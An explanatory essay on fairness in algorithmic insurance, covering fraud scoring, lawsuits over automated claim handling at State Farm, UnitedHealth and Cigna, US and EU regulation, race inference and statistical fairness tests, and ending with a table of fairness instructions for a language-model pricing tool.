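Insurers can't pay every claim without checking it, and under the contractual conception they may check that a loss happened. Many use fraud scores to choose which claims to check. In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each file 1,000 claims. In both groups, 10% of claims with a certain warning sign are fraudulent, compared with 1% of other claims.

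| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claims with the warning sign | 100 | 300 |
| Fraudulent claims, with and without the sign | 10 + 9 | 30 + 7 |
| Honest claims | 981 | 963 |
| Honest claims with the warning sign | 90 | 270 |
| Share of honest claimants who have to wait | 9% | 28% |

The score is calibrated within groups, because a claim with the sign has a 10% chance of being fraudulent whichever group the claimant belongs to. But honest members of group B are three times as likely to wait as honest members of group A.

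An insurer could defend this by pointing out that it has few investigators and that group B's fraud rate is nearly twice as high (3.7% against 1.9%). Catching more fraud keeps premiums down for everybody, including honest members of group B. This would be a good argument if the only goal were to catch the most fraud per investigator.

However, expected loss includes the fraudulent claims an insurer fails to catch. If the insurer may price by group, honest members of group B have already paid for that fraud through higher premiums. If the law forbids pricing by group, paying group B's claims more slowly reintroduces the forbidden distinction just when customers most need their cover.

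Recorded fraud rates can also be self-confirming, because an insurer finds more fraud where it checks more claims. Suppose 3% of claims are fraudulent in both groups, but the insurer checks 10% of group A's claims and 30% of group B's. Per 1,000 claims, it will find three frauds in group A and nine in group B. A model trained on those results, with unchecked claims counted as honest, will estimate group B's fraud rate at three times group A's.

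Even an accurate rate may be the wrong kind of evidence. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. If the organisers sued a spectator at random, the odds would slightly favour them, but most people think they should lose, because they have no evidence about this spectator. Checking a claim requires less evidence than refusing it, so Cohen's example doesn't rule out checks. But it suggests that the reason for a check should concern the claim itself, such as an invoice dated before the storm, rather than the claimant's postcode. The invoice casts doubt on this particular loss, and an honest claimant can explain it, but they have no way to explain away their postcode.

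A higher fraud rate in a group therefore doesn't justify slower payment to its honest members. A warning sign in the claim itself can justify a short delay, even if that sign is more common in one group. The insurer should bear as much of the cost of the delay as it can, for example by paying the undisputed part immediately and adding interest to the rest. It should also check some claims at random, to estimate fraud without bias from its earlier suspicions.

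### Huskey v. State Farm

Jacqueline Huskey and Riian Wynn, both black homeowners in Illinois, allege that the insurer State Farm's automated screening subjects black customers' claims to more scrutiny. Huskey sued in December 2022, and Wynn joined the case in March 2023. The *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2023) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois sets out their accounts. Hail damaged Huskey's roof in June 2021. State Farm took almost four months to decide her claim and then covered only the damage inside the house. In March 2022, a storm blew the roof membrane off Wynn's home and her neighbours' homes. Wynn and a white neighbour, also a State Farm customer, filed claims on the same day. By Wynn's account, her claim took about three months longer than her neighbour's and involved dozens more contacts with staff, and State Farm covered less of her repairs.

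The plaintiffs also rely on a 2021 survey of about 800 State Farm homeowners in the Midwest:

| | White customers | Black customers | Probability of such a gap by chance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| State Farm settled the claim within a month | 39% | 30% | under 5% |
| State Farm asked for extra material | 46% | 64% | under 1% |
| Three or more contacts with staff | 49% | 58% | under 10% |

The gap in paperwork is large and unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap in contacts would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. It is unclear from the court's opinion whether the survey controlled for anything besides race. If black respondents had more complicated losses, some of the difference could arise even if the insurer applied the same standards to everyone. The survey also measures customers' experience, so it can't show that an algorithm caused the gaps.

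On September 11, 2023, Judge Virginia Kendall ruled on State Farm's request to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. Kendall dismissed two of the three claims under the Fair Housing Act, which bans racial discrimination in housing. She let the third proceed as a disparate impact claim, because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged a statistical disparity, a specific policy and a causal link between them. State Farm argued that the case would interfere with state insurance law. Kendall replied that Illinois already requires "prompt, fair and equitable settlement of claims", so the federal claim seemed to complement state law.

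The case has moved slowly since then. In February 2024 a magistrate judge noted that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether such screening tools existed, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure". He told the parties to identify the tools before arguing about their effects. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, in January 2025 the court sided with State Farm in a dispute over evidence, and the parties were still exchanging evidence in February 2026. No court has decided whether State Farm discriminated or whether the case can proceed as a class action.

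In a separate suit, a Chicago property company, Connectors Realty, accuses State Farm of presuming that claims from mostly black postcodes are fraudulent. Claims Journal's *Adjuster's Comment About 'Homeys' Enough to Allow Discrimination Claim to Proceed* (2019) reports that, in an early ruling, the judge found an analysis of refused claims inadequate because it didn't show that State Farm refused claims in African American neighbourhoods more often than its competitors did. He let the case continue because an adjuster had allegedly said there was "a lot of fraud" in such areas. Bloomberg Law's *State Farm Loses Bid to End Insured's Discrimination Claims* (2024) reports that another judge later refused to decide the case for State Farm without a trial, noting testimony from Carla Campbell-Jackson. She had worked in the company's special investigations unit, according to the Minnesota Star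 Tribune. State Farm fired her in 2016 for sharing confidential information, an accusation she denies.

The comparison with other insurers could miss a bias shared by the whole industry. A better study would use one insurer's own claims files to compare its treatment of black and white customers with similar losses. Huskey and Wynn allege that State Farm could do this cheaply. If so, insurers have little excuse for relying on customer surveys instead.

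### Offers tuned to what a claimant will accept

An insurer can also underpay customers without refusing any claims. Suppose two customers each have a covered loss worth 10,000. A model predicts that one, who has savings and a lawyer, will hold out for the full amount, while the other, who is behind on the rent, will accept 7,000. If the insurer offers each customer the predicted amount, it saves 3,000. This resembles charging higher premiums to customers who seldom shop around, but it is worse because a claimant can't switch insurers for a loss that has already happened.

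Insurers can reply that a settlement is voluntary and that quick money has value. Bargaining is legitimate when the value of a claim is uncertain. If an injured person has a 60% chance of winning 50,000 in court, an offer of 30,000 reflects the strength of the case. It is useful to distinguish facts that change what the claim is worth, such as witness evidence, from facts that change only what the claimant will accept, such as an overdraft. The objection to using the second kind of fact is strongest when the claimant is the insurer's customer, to whom it has promised payment. Someone the customer injured has no contract with the insurer, so more of the negotiation is ordinary bargaining, though exploiting that person's poverty still looks unfair.

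Group tests would detect this practice only by chance. If desperate people were equally common in both groups, average payments could match even though every desperate claimant lost 3,000.

Recent litigation mostly concerns a cruder problem, valuation methods that allegedly underpay many customers at once. In September 2025, an Arkansas jury found that State Farm had breached its contracts when it valued written-off cars using reports from the software company Audatex. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Brian Glasser, said in an interview that working out what the software was doing had cost half a million dollars (Cousins, 2025, *Jury Finds State Farm Breached Contract to Pay Cash Value*). The case covers about 37,000 people, and Glasser gave $600 as the sort of amount an individual had lost. Losses of that size would total around $22 million, but none of these customers could sensibly have sued alone.

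Other courts have made such collective cases harder to bring. Bloomberg Law's *State Farm Wins Bid to Decertify Totaled Car Value Class Action* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court voted 10 to 7 to undo a class action covering 90,000 cars. The majority held that State Farm had a right to show it had paid individual owners fair value. Simpson's *GEICO Avoids Class Action Over Totaled Vehicle Payouts in New Jersey* (2026) reports that a federal judge also declined to approve a class action against GEICO.

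The appeals court has a point, because an owner who received the full value of the car has no complaint under the contractual conception. But if each claim needs its own hearing, insurers can keep the money from small underpayments that nobody can afford to challenge. A cheap independent review might solve this better than either kind of lawsuit. Insurance Journal's *State Farm's $47.86M Oklahoma Settlement May Include Partially Paid Claims* (2026) describes a November 2026 settlement under which roof claims that State Farm closed without payment may qualify for such a review.

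### Automated denial of medical care

UnitedHealth, the American health insurer, faces a lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool from its subsidiary naviHealth that projects how long patients will need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs are patients, or the estates of patients, with Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to the government's health insurance for older people. They allege that UnitedHealth cut off payment based on the projections instead of doctors' judgment.

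The plaintiffs' case depends on UnitedHealthcare's promise that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about care (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). They don't allege that the tool treated one race or sex worse than another. Judge John Tunheim held that federal Medicare law displaced several of their claims. He let them sue for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith, because a court could decide those claims by asking whether the insurer had kept its promise.

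Suppose 100 patients have the same age and diagnosis. Half need 10 days of care and half need 20, so a perfectly calibrated model projects 15 days for each. If the insurer stops paying at day 15, 50 patients lose five days of care they needed. The other 50 still go home on day 10, so the insurer pays for 1,250 days in total instead of the 1,500 needed. An accurate average is a good basis for a premium, but using it to cap individual claims underpays patients as a group whenever their needs vary around it.

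Now suppose groups A and B contain the same mix of patients. The same share of each group loses care, so the insurer passes demographic parity, separation and calibration within groups. A swap test, which changes only a patient's group and compares the answers, would show no difference either. The distinction between this case and *Huskey* matters because an insurer could treat every group identically and still fail to assess anyone individually. It could also have a doctor study every file and still let that doctor's prejudices affect the result, so it needs to check for both failures.

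UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* reports that Optum, another UnitedHealth business, says the tool supports care and physicians decide. But a physician can decide in name only. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites an investigation in which the health news site STAT reported that managers had set staff a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days. If that is right, staff had little room to respond to individual patients' needs.

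The plaintiffs allege an error rate of 90% and say that UnitedHealth relied on only about 0.2% of members appealing, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*. The 90% is the share of appeals that succeeded. At these rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals, of which 180 would succeed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the other 99,800 denials could be much lower. Still, an insurer that loses nine appeals in ten has good reason to examine a sample of the denials that weren't appealed. A 2024 Senate investigation also found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it started using naviHealth and nH Predict, but this doesn't establish how many of the extra denials were wrong.

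The plaintiffs may learn more soon, because a magistrate judge's *Order* (2026) of March 9 required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether it was meant to replace doctors' decisions, its expected savings and staff pay incentives. The insurer can withhold the source code and underlying data. Georgetown Law's tracker, which lists filings up to September 18, 2026, shows no ruling on whether the case can be a class action. Under a timetable from May, the case would be ready for trial in December 2027, but the court has since begun to extend the deadlines.

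One of the plaintiffs' theories of damages, set out in *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), is that members overpaid for their plans because of the insurer's conduct. This theory fits the contractual conception especially well because it treats individual assessment as part of what customers bought. On this theory, a member could have lost something even if a doctor would also have refused the claim.

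Two similar cases are under way. Humana, another health insurer, faces a suit over its use of nH Predict. A federal court in Kentucky let claims for breach of contract, bad faith, unjust enrichment and fraud proceed in August 2025, according to the parties' *Rule 26(f) Report* (2025). The insurer Cigna faces a suit over PxDx, which matches procedures to diagnoses. According to Courthouse News, the news organisation ProPublica reported that a single Cigna doctor could use PxDx to deny as many as 60,000 claims a month, at 1.2 seconds each. The judge in the Cigna case held that letting an algorithm decide medical necessity could plausibly violate the plans' terms, according to the insurance broker NFP. As of August 2026, the trial was scheduled for November 30, 2027, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

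### Rules requiring a person to review denials

American states have started to require individual assessment by law. California already allowed only licensed clinicians to issue denials based on medical necessity. Since January 2025, it has also required health insurers' AI tools to consider the patient's own history and circumstances, and barred them from relying solely on group data. Since September 2025, Texas has banned automated systems from making such denials, even in part. In Arizona, a rule in effect since July 2026 requires a medical director to review each denial individually and exercise independent judgment.

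In September 2026, Connecticut announced rules for how health insurers use AI in two plans, the State Employee Health Plan and the Partnership Plan. The plans have more than 270,000 members (Udoma, 2026, *CT regulates the use of AI in state health plans*). The state's comptroller, Sean Scanlon, wants legislators to enact similar rules for all state-regulated health plans (Golvala, 2026, *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*).

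Requiring human review only for denials is sensible because a mistaken denial can leave one patient without care, while a mistaken approval spreads a small cost over the whole pool. But a signature alone achieves little, since a doctor spending 1.2 seconds on each denial could sign 60,000 a month in 20 hours. A reviewer who reads only a language model's summary of the file may also miss anything the summary omits. A better rule would require that reviewers have the full record, enough time and no targets that penalize them for disagreeing with the tool. Regulators could also require insurers to publish how often reviewers overrule the tool and how often patients win on appeal.

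These state rules apply to health insurance, so they wouldn't help a homeowner like Huskey. Her complaint is also largely about delay and extra paperwork, which an insurer can impose without formally denying a claim.

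## How regulators turn fairness into statistical tests

A regulator that tells insurers not to discriminate unfairly still has to decide what they should calculate and how large the result may be. Regulators seldom name the conception of fairness they have in mind, but the calculation they choose usually shows which one it is.

| Regime | Closest conception | What insurers should measure | Largest permitted gap |
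|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2021 law | Equal outcomes, with an allowance for losses | Left to later regulations | None stated |
| Colorado, draft testing rule | Conditional demographic parity, then a search for proxies | Approvals and premiums by inferred race | 5 percentage points, or 5% of the average premium |
| New York, 2024 circular letter | Disparate impact | Harm to protected groups, by metrics the insurer chooses | None stated |
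| US commissioners' model bulletin | Actuarial fairness | No specific quantity | None stated |
| EU AI Act | Existing discrimination law | Biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination | None stated |

### Colorado

Colorado has come closest to prescribing a test. The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Protecting Consumers from Unfair Discrimination in Insurance Practices* (SB 21-169) covers external data, such as credit scores, shopping habits and occupation, and the models that use them. Under the law, an insurer discriminates unfairly if the data correlate with a protected trait, their use disproportionately harms people with that trait, and the harm "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses and costs.

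People could read that last condition in different ways. Under the unawareness price, group B in the worked portfolio pays 132 more than group A on average. An insurer could argue that this is well below the 260 difference between the two groups' losses, so none of it is excessive. A critic could argue that the 72 caused by the proxy effect is excessive. The insurer's reading is close to actuarial fairness, and the critic's leads to the discrimination-free price.

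The law leaves the choice of test to the state's insurance commissioner. It doesn't require insurers to ask customers their race, and it keeps the information insurers file confidential, so outsiders can't easily check the results.

The Colorado regulation now in force is mostly about governance. The state adopted it for life insurers on September 21, 2023, according to Locke Lord's *Colorado Exposes Draft Life Insurance AI Data Testing Regulations for Unfair Discrimination* (2023). InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025) reports that the state extended it to car and health insurers from October 15, 2025. Insurers must keep an inventory of their models, take responsibility for models they buy from vendors, and document how they test for unfair discrimination. But an insurer that picks its own test can pick one that its prices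 are bound to pass. Since July 1, 2026, car and health insurers have also had to show evidence of compliance on request.

A separate draft rule for life insurance, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*, would take away that choice. The division published it in September 2023 and planned to receive the first results in April 2024, but Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, still describe it as a draft. The test has four steps:

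1. Infer whether each applicant is Hispanic, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, or white.
2. Compare each minority group's approval rate, and its premium per $1,000 of cover, with those of white applicants. The insurer may control for policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use.
3. Stop if the difference is not statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce one this large at least 5% of the time. Also stop if it is below 5 percentage points for approvals or 5% of the average premium.
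4. Otherwise, fit a model containing all the underwriting factors, once with race and once without. If the weight on any external factor differs between the two versions, treat that factor as unfairly discriminatory and fix the problem.

The second step resembles conditional demographic parity with a very short list of legitimate factors. Health isn't on the list, so an insurer would still have to go to step 4 even if differences in illness caused the entire gap. The draft tests only for race and ethnicity and accepts gender as a control, although the law, SB 21-169, also protects religion, disability and sexual orientation.

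### New York and the model bulletin

In Circular Letter No. 7, issued in July 2024, New York's financial regulator explains how it interprets existing law on underwriting and pricing. The letter sets out three steps that follow disparate impact doctrine. An insurer should check whether a model disproportionately harms a protected group, look for a legitimate explanation if it does, and then look for a less discriminatory alternative.

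The draft letter that the regulator had proposed that January offered a choice of metrics. One is the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's outcome by another's. By convention, employment lawyers start to worry when the ratio falls below 0.80. Huang and Hooker point out that the proposal doesn't settle whether insurers should control for risk before they calculate such metrics. The unawareness price has a ratio of 0.79, just below the threshold, but within each occupation the ratio is exactly 1. An insurer free to choose would presumably report the ratio of 1.

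Most other states that have acted follow the model bulletin on AI that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) adopted in December 2023. Under the bulletin, as summarised in JD Supra's *The National Association of Insurance Commissioners has Entered the AI Chat*, insurers' decisions must not be arbitrary, capricious or unfairly discriminatory, whatever tools they use. This keeps the old actuarial standard for prices. The Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (2025) states that existing discrimination law applies to decisions made with AI. Connecticut's version adds an annual certification, according to Day Pitney's *Connecticut Insurance Department Adopts NAIC Model AI Bulletin* (2024).

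The bulletin recommends testing for bias, but nearly a third of the health insurers in an NAIC survey did not regularly test their models for it, according to Fenwick's *Tracking The Evolution Of AI Insurance Regulation In 2025*. The NAIC reports that 84% of the insurers in the same survey said they used AI or machine learning.

Regulators have started asking insurers for evidence. The NAIC is piloting an evaluation tool, a set of questionnaires that examiners can use to ask an insurer about its AI systems, their governance and their data. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reports that the NAIC widened the pilot to include machine learning in September 2026. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) describes AI governance as moving "from the policy manual into the examination file". A questionnaire can reveal that an insurer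 has never tested a model, but it gives the examiner no basis for deciding whether a gap of 60 is too large.

Connecticut is one of two states that may soon go further. It has proposed ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims, and insurers would need ways to halt unauthorised AI actions (Rodriguez, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, December 4, 2026). Repeated testing is sensible because a model that passes in January may behave differently after an update in March.

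California's insurance department is still gathering information before it decides whether new safeguards are needed. According to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026), it has sent insurers a survey due on December 30 and scheduled a public workshop for December 15, with fairness among the topics.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI systems as high-risk if they assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Car and home insurance fall outside this category. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law. The act lets them process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, if they cannot detect and correct the biases any other way. Before using such a system, insurers must also assess how it could affect people's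 fundamental rights. The act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, published an opinion in August 2025 on the AI systems that the high-risk rules leave out. In it, EIOPA explains how existing insurance law applies to these systems and asks for safeguards in proportion to the risk, including efforts to remove bias from data and monitor results. Neither the opinion nor the high-risk rules set a maximum gap between groups. Europe therefore still takes its conception of fairness from its older discrimination law, which requires anti-classification for sex and a justification for neutral factors that disadvantage one group.

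### Inferring race from names and addresses

American insurers usually have no record of customers' race, so Colorado's draft tells them to estimate it. The method is called Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding, or BIFSG. It starts with the racial mix of people who share the customer's surname, then adjusts for first name and place of residence:

P(race | surname, first name, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(first name | race) × P(area | race)

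The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the last step is to scale the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose 70% of people with a customer's surname are white and 30% are black. The customer's first name is twice as common among black people as among white people, and a black person is four times as likely as a white person to live in the customer's area. The weights are 0.7 for white and 0.3 × 2 × 4 = 2.4 for black, so the probability that the customer is black is 2.4 / 3.1, or 77%. The formula assumes that names and areas are unrelated among people of the same race. This is doubtful, since richer families may live in different areas and choose different names from poorer families of the same race.

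Random errors in group labels hide disparities. Suppose an insurer in the worked portfolio mislabels 20% of each group, regardless of what its members pay. The gap under the unawareness price then appears to be 79 instead of 132, and the adverse impact ratio rises from 0.79 to 0.87, so the insurer passes a test it should have failed.

Mistakes that depend on address can exaggerate disparities instead. Suppose two districts are equally large, and everyone pays 400 in one and 600 in the other. Group A makes up 70% of the cheaper district and 30% of the more expensive one, so the true gap between the groups' average payments is 80. An insurer that assigned everyone to the majority group in their district would measure a gap of 200. Weighting each person's payment by their probability of belonging to each group would give the right answer here, but Colorado's draft calls for separate yes-or-no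 variables, which suggests putting each person in one category.

A larger sample doesn't fix either problem, because the proportion of wrong labels stays the same. An insurer could ask a few thousand customers to state their race voluntarily and use their answers to estimate the errors. This would be more informative than running BIFSG on another million names, provided the customers who answer resemble those who don't.

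### The regression behind the parity test

Huang and Hooker show how an auditor could test prices for conditional demographic parity. The auditor fits a regression, a formula that explains prices by several factors at once:

premium = μ + β × (1 if in group B, 0 if in group A) + γ × L + r

L represents the legitimate rating factors, γ their weights, μ a base amount, and r the part of the premium the formula doesn't explain. The coefficient β, which parity requires to be zero, is the estimated difference in premium between people in the two groups who have the same legitimate factors.

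In the worked portfolio, with occupation as the legitimate factor, β is 200 for the actuarially fair prices and zero for the unawareness price. But the regression estimates one gap for everyone. If an insurer overcharged young members of group B by 100 and undercharged an equal number of older members by 100, β could be zero even though every member of the group paid the wrong price.

### Why ordinary standard errors fail

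The standard error of an estimate of β measures how much the estimate would typically vary from one sample of prices to another. The usual formula for this error assumes that the unexplained part, r, is random noise that is equally large for everyone, which is a reasonable starting point for crop yields or blood pressure. But a conventional pricing algorithm always gives the same customer the same price, so r contains no noise. It consists of everything the auditor's simple formula leaves out, such as territory surcharges, which can vary much more in one group than in the other.

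Suppose an auditor compares 900 mostly white areas with 100 mostly minority ones, and the unexplained part has a standard deviation of 50 in the white areas and 150 in the minority areas. The ordinary formula pools the two spreads and gives a standard error of about 7 for the gap between the groups. Allowing each group its own spread gives the correct figure, about 15. If the two spreads were swapped, the ordinary formula would overstate the standard error, giving about 15 instead of 7.

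Huang and Hooker therefore use a "sandwich" estimator. The ordinary covariance matrix, from which the standard errors come, is σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, where X is the table of factors and σ² is the average squared residual. The sandwich version is

(XᵀX)⁻¹ (Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ rᵢ²) (XᵀX)⁻¹

where each customer's squared residual stays attached to that customer's own factors, xᵢ. (In practice they use a variant called HC3, which also corrects for unusual customers who pull the fitted line towards themselves.) Statisticians have used this estimator for decades when noise is uneven. What is new is the argument that auditors of pricing algorithms need it even though there is no noise at all.

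The correction matters only when the auditor has a sample. An insurer that can price its whole portfolio can calculate the gap for its current customers with no sampling error.

### Putting the burden of proof on the insurer

A conventional significance test assumes that the gap is zero and checks whether the data contradict this. An insurer with few customers, or one that hands over little data, can pass because nobody can tell how large its gap is.

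An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the gap is at least as large as the tolerance. The insurer passes only if the data rule this out. Huang and Hooker borrow the method from drug regulation, where manufacturers use it to show that a generic drug works like the original. The auditor calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap, which is the estimated gap plus or minus 1.645 standard errors. The insurer passes if the whole interval lies within the tolerance and fails if the whole interval lies outside it. Otherwise the verdict is "insufficient information", and the auditor has to collect more data.

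With an average premium of 550, Colorado's 5% would be a tolerance of 27.50. Three invented insurers would fare as follows:

| Estimated gap | Standard error | 90% interval | Colorado's draft | Equivalence test |
|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 3 to 7 | No further testing | Pass |
| 60 | 10 | 44 to 76 | Further testing | Fail |
| 60 | 40 | −6 to 126 | No further testing | Insufficient information |

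Huang and Hooker criticise the draft partly because a significance test on a large dataset will flag trivial gaps, but Colorado's 5% threshold already deals with this, as the first row shows. Their other criticism, that the draft would let an insurer stop testing because its data are poor, is much stronger. The insurer in the last row could stop testing even though it may be charging one group 126 more than the other.

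The equivalence test is harder for small insurers to pass. The closer an insurer's true gap is to the tolerance, the more data it needs, and halving the distance between them quadruples the required sample. This is a modest burden in pricing, where an insurer can easily run thousands of extra customer profiles through its algorithm. It would be a heavier burden in claims handling, where the insurer can't produce more genuine claims.

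The test also needs a tolerance, which can't be derived from statistics. Huang and Hooker take theirs from existing rules and proposals, and say future work should link tolerances to the cost to consumers. With a 5% tolerance, a customer paying $2,000 a year could pay $100 more because of their group, and the insurer would still pass.

### Thirty-four insurers in Illinois

Huang and Hooker applied these methods to car insurance quotes that the news organisation ProPublica and the magazine Consumer Reports published in 2017. The data cover 34 companies in 923 Illinois zip codes. Every quote is for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old female schoolteacher with excellent credit, no accidents and a 2016 Toyota Camry. In 104 of the zip codes, at least half the residents are not white.

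The average premium was $482 in these minority zip codes and $356 elsewhere, a difference of about 35%. The state's measure of risk, insurers' average losses per insured vehicle, was only about 12% higher in the minority zip codes. The regression controlled for this measure and for whether the zip code was in Chicago. It used the logarithm of the premium, so that β translates into a percentage difference.

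All 34 companies failed. Depending on the company, the driver would pay $34 to $158 more a year in a minority zip code than in a white one with comparable risk:

| Company | Extra cost per year | Ratio of minority to white premiums |
|---|---:|---:|
| Metropolitan Property & Casualty | $158 | 1.43 |
| Allstate Indemnity | $138 | 1.37 |
| State Farm Mutual | $92 | 1.25 |
| GEICO General | $66 | 1.18 |
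| USAA Casualty | $35 | 1.10 |
| Garrison Property & Casualty | $34 | 1.09 |

To pass, a company had to meet both of two tolerances, a gap within 5% of the average premium ($18.51) and a ratio between 0.80 and 1.25. The first tolerance determined the results. Going by the published confidence intervals, 17 companies would have passed on the ratio alone, nine would have failed and eight would have needed more data. A regulator that used only the 80% rule from employment law would therefore have cleared half the companies that failed here.

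The sandwich correction changed none of these test results. Corrected standard errors ranged from 0.69 to 1.78 times the ordinary ones, but the gaps were so large that the tests would have detected them with either. The correction would matter more for insurers whose gaps are close to the tolerance.

James Lynch of the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, called the original investigation "inaccurate, unfair and irresponsible" in 2017. Insurers reasonably objected that average losses across all companies are a poor guide to any one company's risk. The losses date from 2012 to 2014, and the regression explains only about 44% of the variation in a typical company's prices. Some of the remaining variation could reflect real differences in local risk that the state's measure misses. The 34 companies also include several from the same corporate groups (the two State Farm companies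 have almost identical results), so they provide less independent evidence than 34 unrelated companies would.

The data also describe places, so a white schoolteacher in a minority zip code would get the same high quote as a black one. Quotes for one careful driver don't show what 50-year-olds with two accidents pay, and prices from 2017 are weak evidence of today's. Huang and Hooker accept these limits and present the exercise as an illustration of their method. It is still good evidence that something other than the state's risk measure made insurance more expensive in minority areas. An insurer could use its own claims data to show whether the cause was risk that the state's measure missed, and an equivalence test would require it to do so.

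### Comparing coefficients to find proxies

To test for proxy discrimination, Huang and Hooker run two regressions, one without the protected trait and one with it, and see whether the coefficient on a suspected proxy changes. Colorado's fourth step works the same way. The change follows a simple rule:

shift in the factor's coefficient = group's coefficient × how strongly group membership varies with the factor

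In the example portfolio, when the regression's outcome variable is losses, the coefficient on construction work shifts by 200 × 0.6 = 120, which is the whole proxy effect.

The shift needs its own standard error, and the usual formula is wrong here because it treats the two regressions as independent when both use the same prices. If two estimates each have a standard error of 10 and a correlation of 0.99, their difference has a standard error of 1.4, but the formula for independent estimates gives 14. The correct figure is much smaller because the two estimates share most of their error, which cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

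In the Illinois data, the suspected proxy was the state's risk measure. None of the 34 companies showed a significant shift without the correction, but all of them did with it. Huang and Hooker also required the coefficient to change by more than 10% before flagging a company, and 16 companies met both conditions.

The correction is clearly in the right direction, but its exact size may be wrong because the printed formula uses the log premiums instead of the residuals. A standard error shouldn't depend on the unit of currency, but converting dollars to cents would add the same constant to every log premium and change the formula's result, even though the shift would stay the same.

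The proxy test also adds less to the parity test than the two sets of results suggest. Every company's regression uses the same zip codes, so the second term in the rule above is the same for all of them. In the published figures, each company's shift is about 0.092 times its parity gap. The difference comes from the 10% condition, which divides the shift by the weight a company's prices give to the risk measure. This condition flags USAA Casualty, which charges $35 more in minority zip codes, and clears State Farm Mutual, which charges $92 more. A regulator that pursued the 16 flagged companies first would not be starting with the largest gaps.

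### Prices or losses?

The choice of what the regression explains, known as the response, matters more than any of these refinements. In the worked portfolio, the coefficient on construction work comes out as follows:

| Response | Without group | With group | Shift |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Losses | 220 | 100 | 120 |
| Actuarially fair price | 220 | 100 | 120 |
| Unawareness price | 220 | 220 | 0 |
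| Discrimination-free price | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The unawareness price is the standard example of proxy discrimination, but the test on prices does not detect it. That price depends only on occupation, so once the regression includes occupation, group explains no further variation in price. The coefficient on group and the shift are therefore both zero. With losses as the response, the coefficient falls from 220 to 100, which shows the full proxy effect of 120.

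Colorado's draft uses approvals and premiums as the response variables. If a regulator applied it to this portfolio with no controls in the second step, the insurer would find that group B pays 132 more, or 24% of the average premium, and would move on to the fourth step. It would get 220 both times in that step and conclude that no factor needed fixing.

Most pricing formulas multiply the effects of rating factors, so a linear regression fits real prices only roughly, and its coefficients can shift a little for reasons unrelated to proxies. Because the draft treats any difference as unfair discrimination, its test could flag harmless factors in a complicated pricing formula, as well as miss a serious proxy in a simple one.

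The Illinois test found shifts in prices only because its regression left out most of what the companies use to set them. If the regression included every rating factor and fitted the prices exactly, the shifts would disappear for any company that didn't use race directly. Huang and Hooker say that the response variable should match the regulator's question, and they list premiums and expected losses among the options. Losses are the better choice for testing proxy discrimination, and the Federal Trade Commission used them in its 2007 study of credit scores, which modelled the cost of claims.

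Losses alone aren't enough either, because they don't depend on what the insurer charges. The coefficient would still fall from 220 to 100 for an insurer that had already switched to discrimination-free prices. A better test would compare the effect of construction work on the premium with its effect on losses after controlling for group. These effects are 220 and 100 for the unawareness price, and both are 100 for the discrimination-free price. A regulator can order an insurer to run this comparison, but journalists collecting quotes from websites can't run it because it requires each customer's claims.

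## Writing each conception into instructions for a language model

An insurer that uses a language model has to tell it what to aim for, usually in a prompt, the text the model receives with each case. "Be fair" is too vague, because a construction worker in group B would pay anything from 550 to 700 depending on which conception from the earlier sections the insurer follows. The table gives a more definite instruction for each conception.

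| Conception | Instruction | What the model needs | Where compliance shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuarial fairness | "Charge each driver the expected loss of their class." | Claims data, or a pricing model it can call | Across thousands of policies |
| Solidarity | "Charge every driver 550." | A price that someone has worked out for the whole pool | In one answer, though only the portfolio shows whether 550 covers the costs |
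| Anti-classification | "The driver's group must not change your answer." | A file that doesn't reveal the group, or the ability to ignore it | In two answers to the same case with the group swapped |
| No proxy discrimination | "Charge for the effect of the job, not for what the job reveals about group." | Separate loss estimates for each group | In a comparison of prices with losses, controlling for group |
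| Demographic parity | "Charge both groups the same on average." | Every driver's group and price | Across the portfolio |
| Conditional demographic parity | "Charge both groups the same on average within each occupation." | The same, plus a list of legitimate factors | Across the portfolio |
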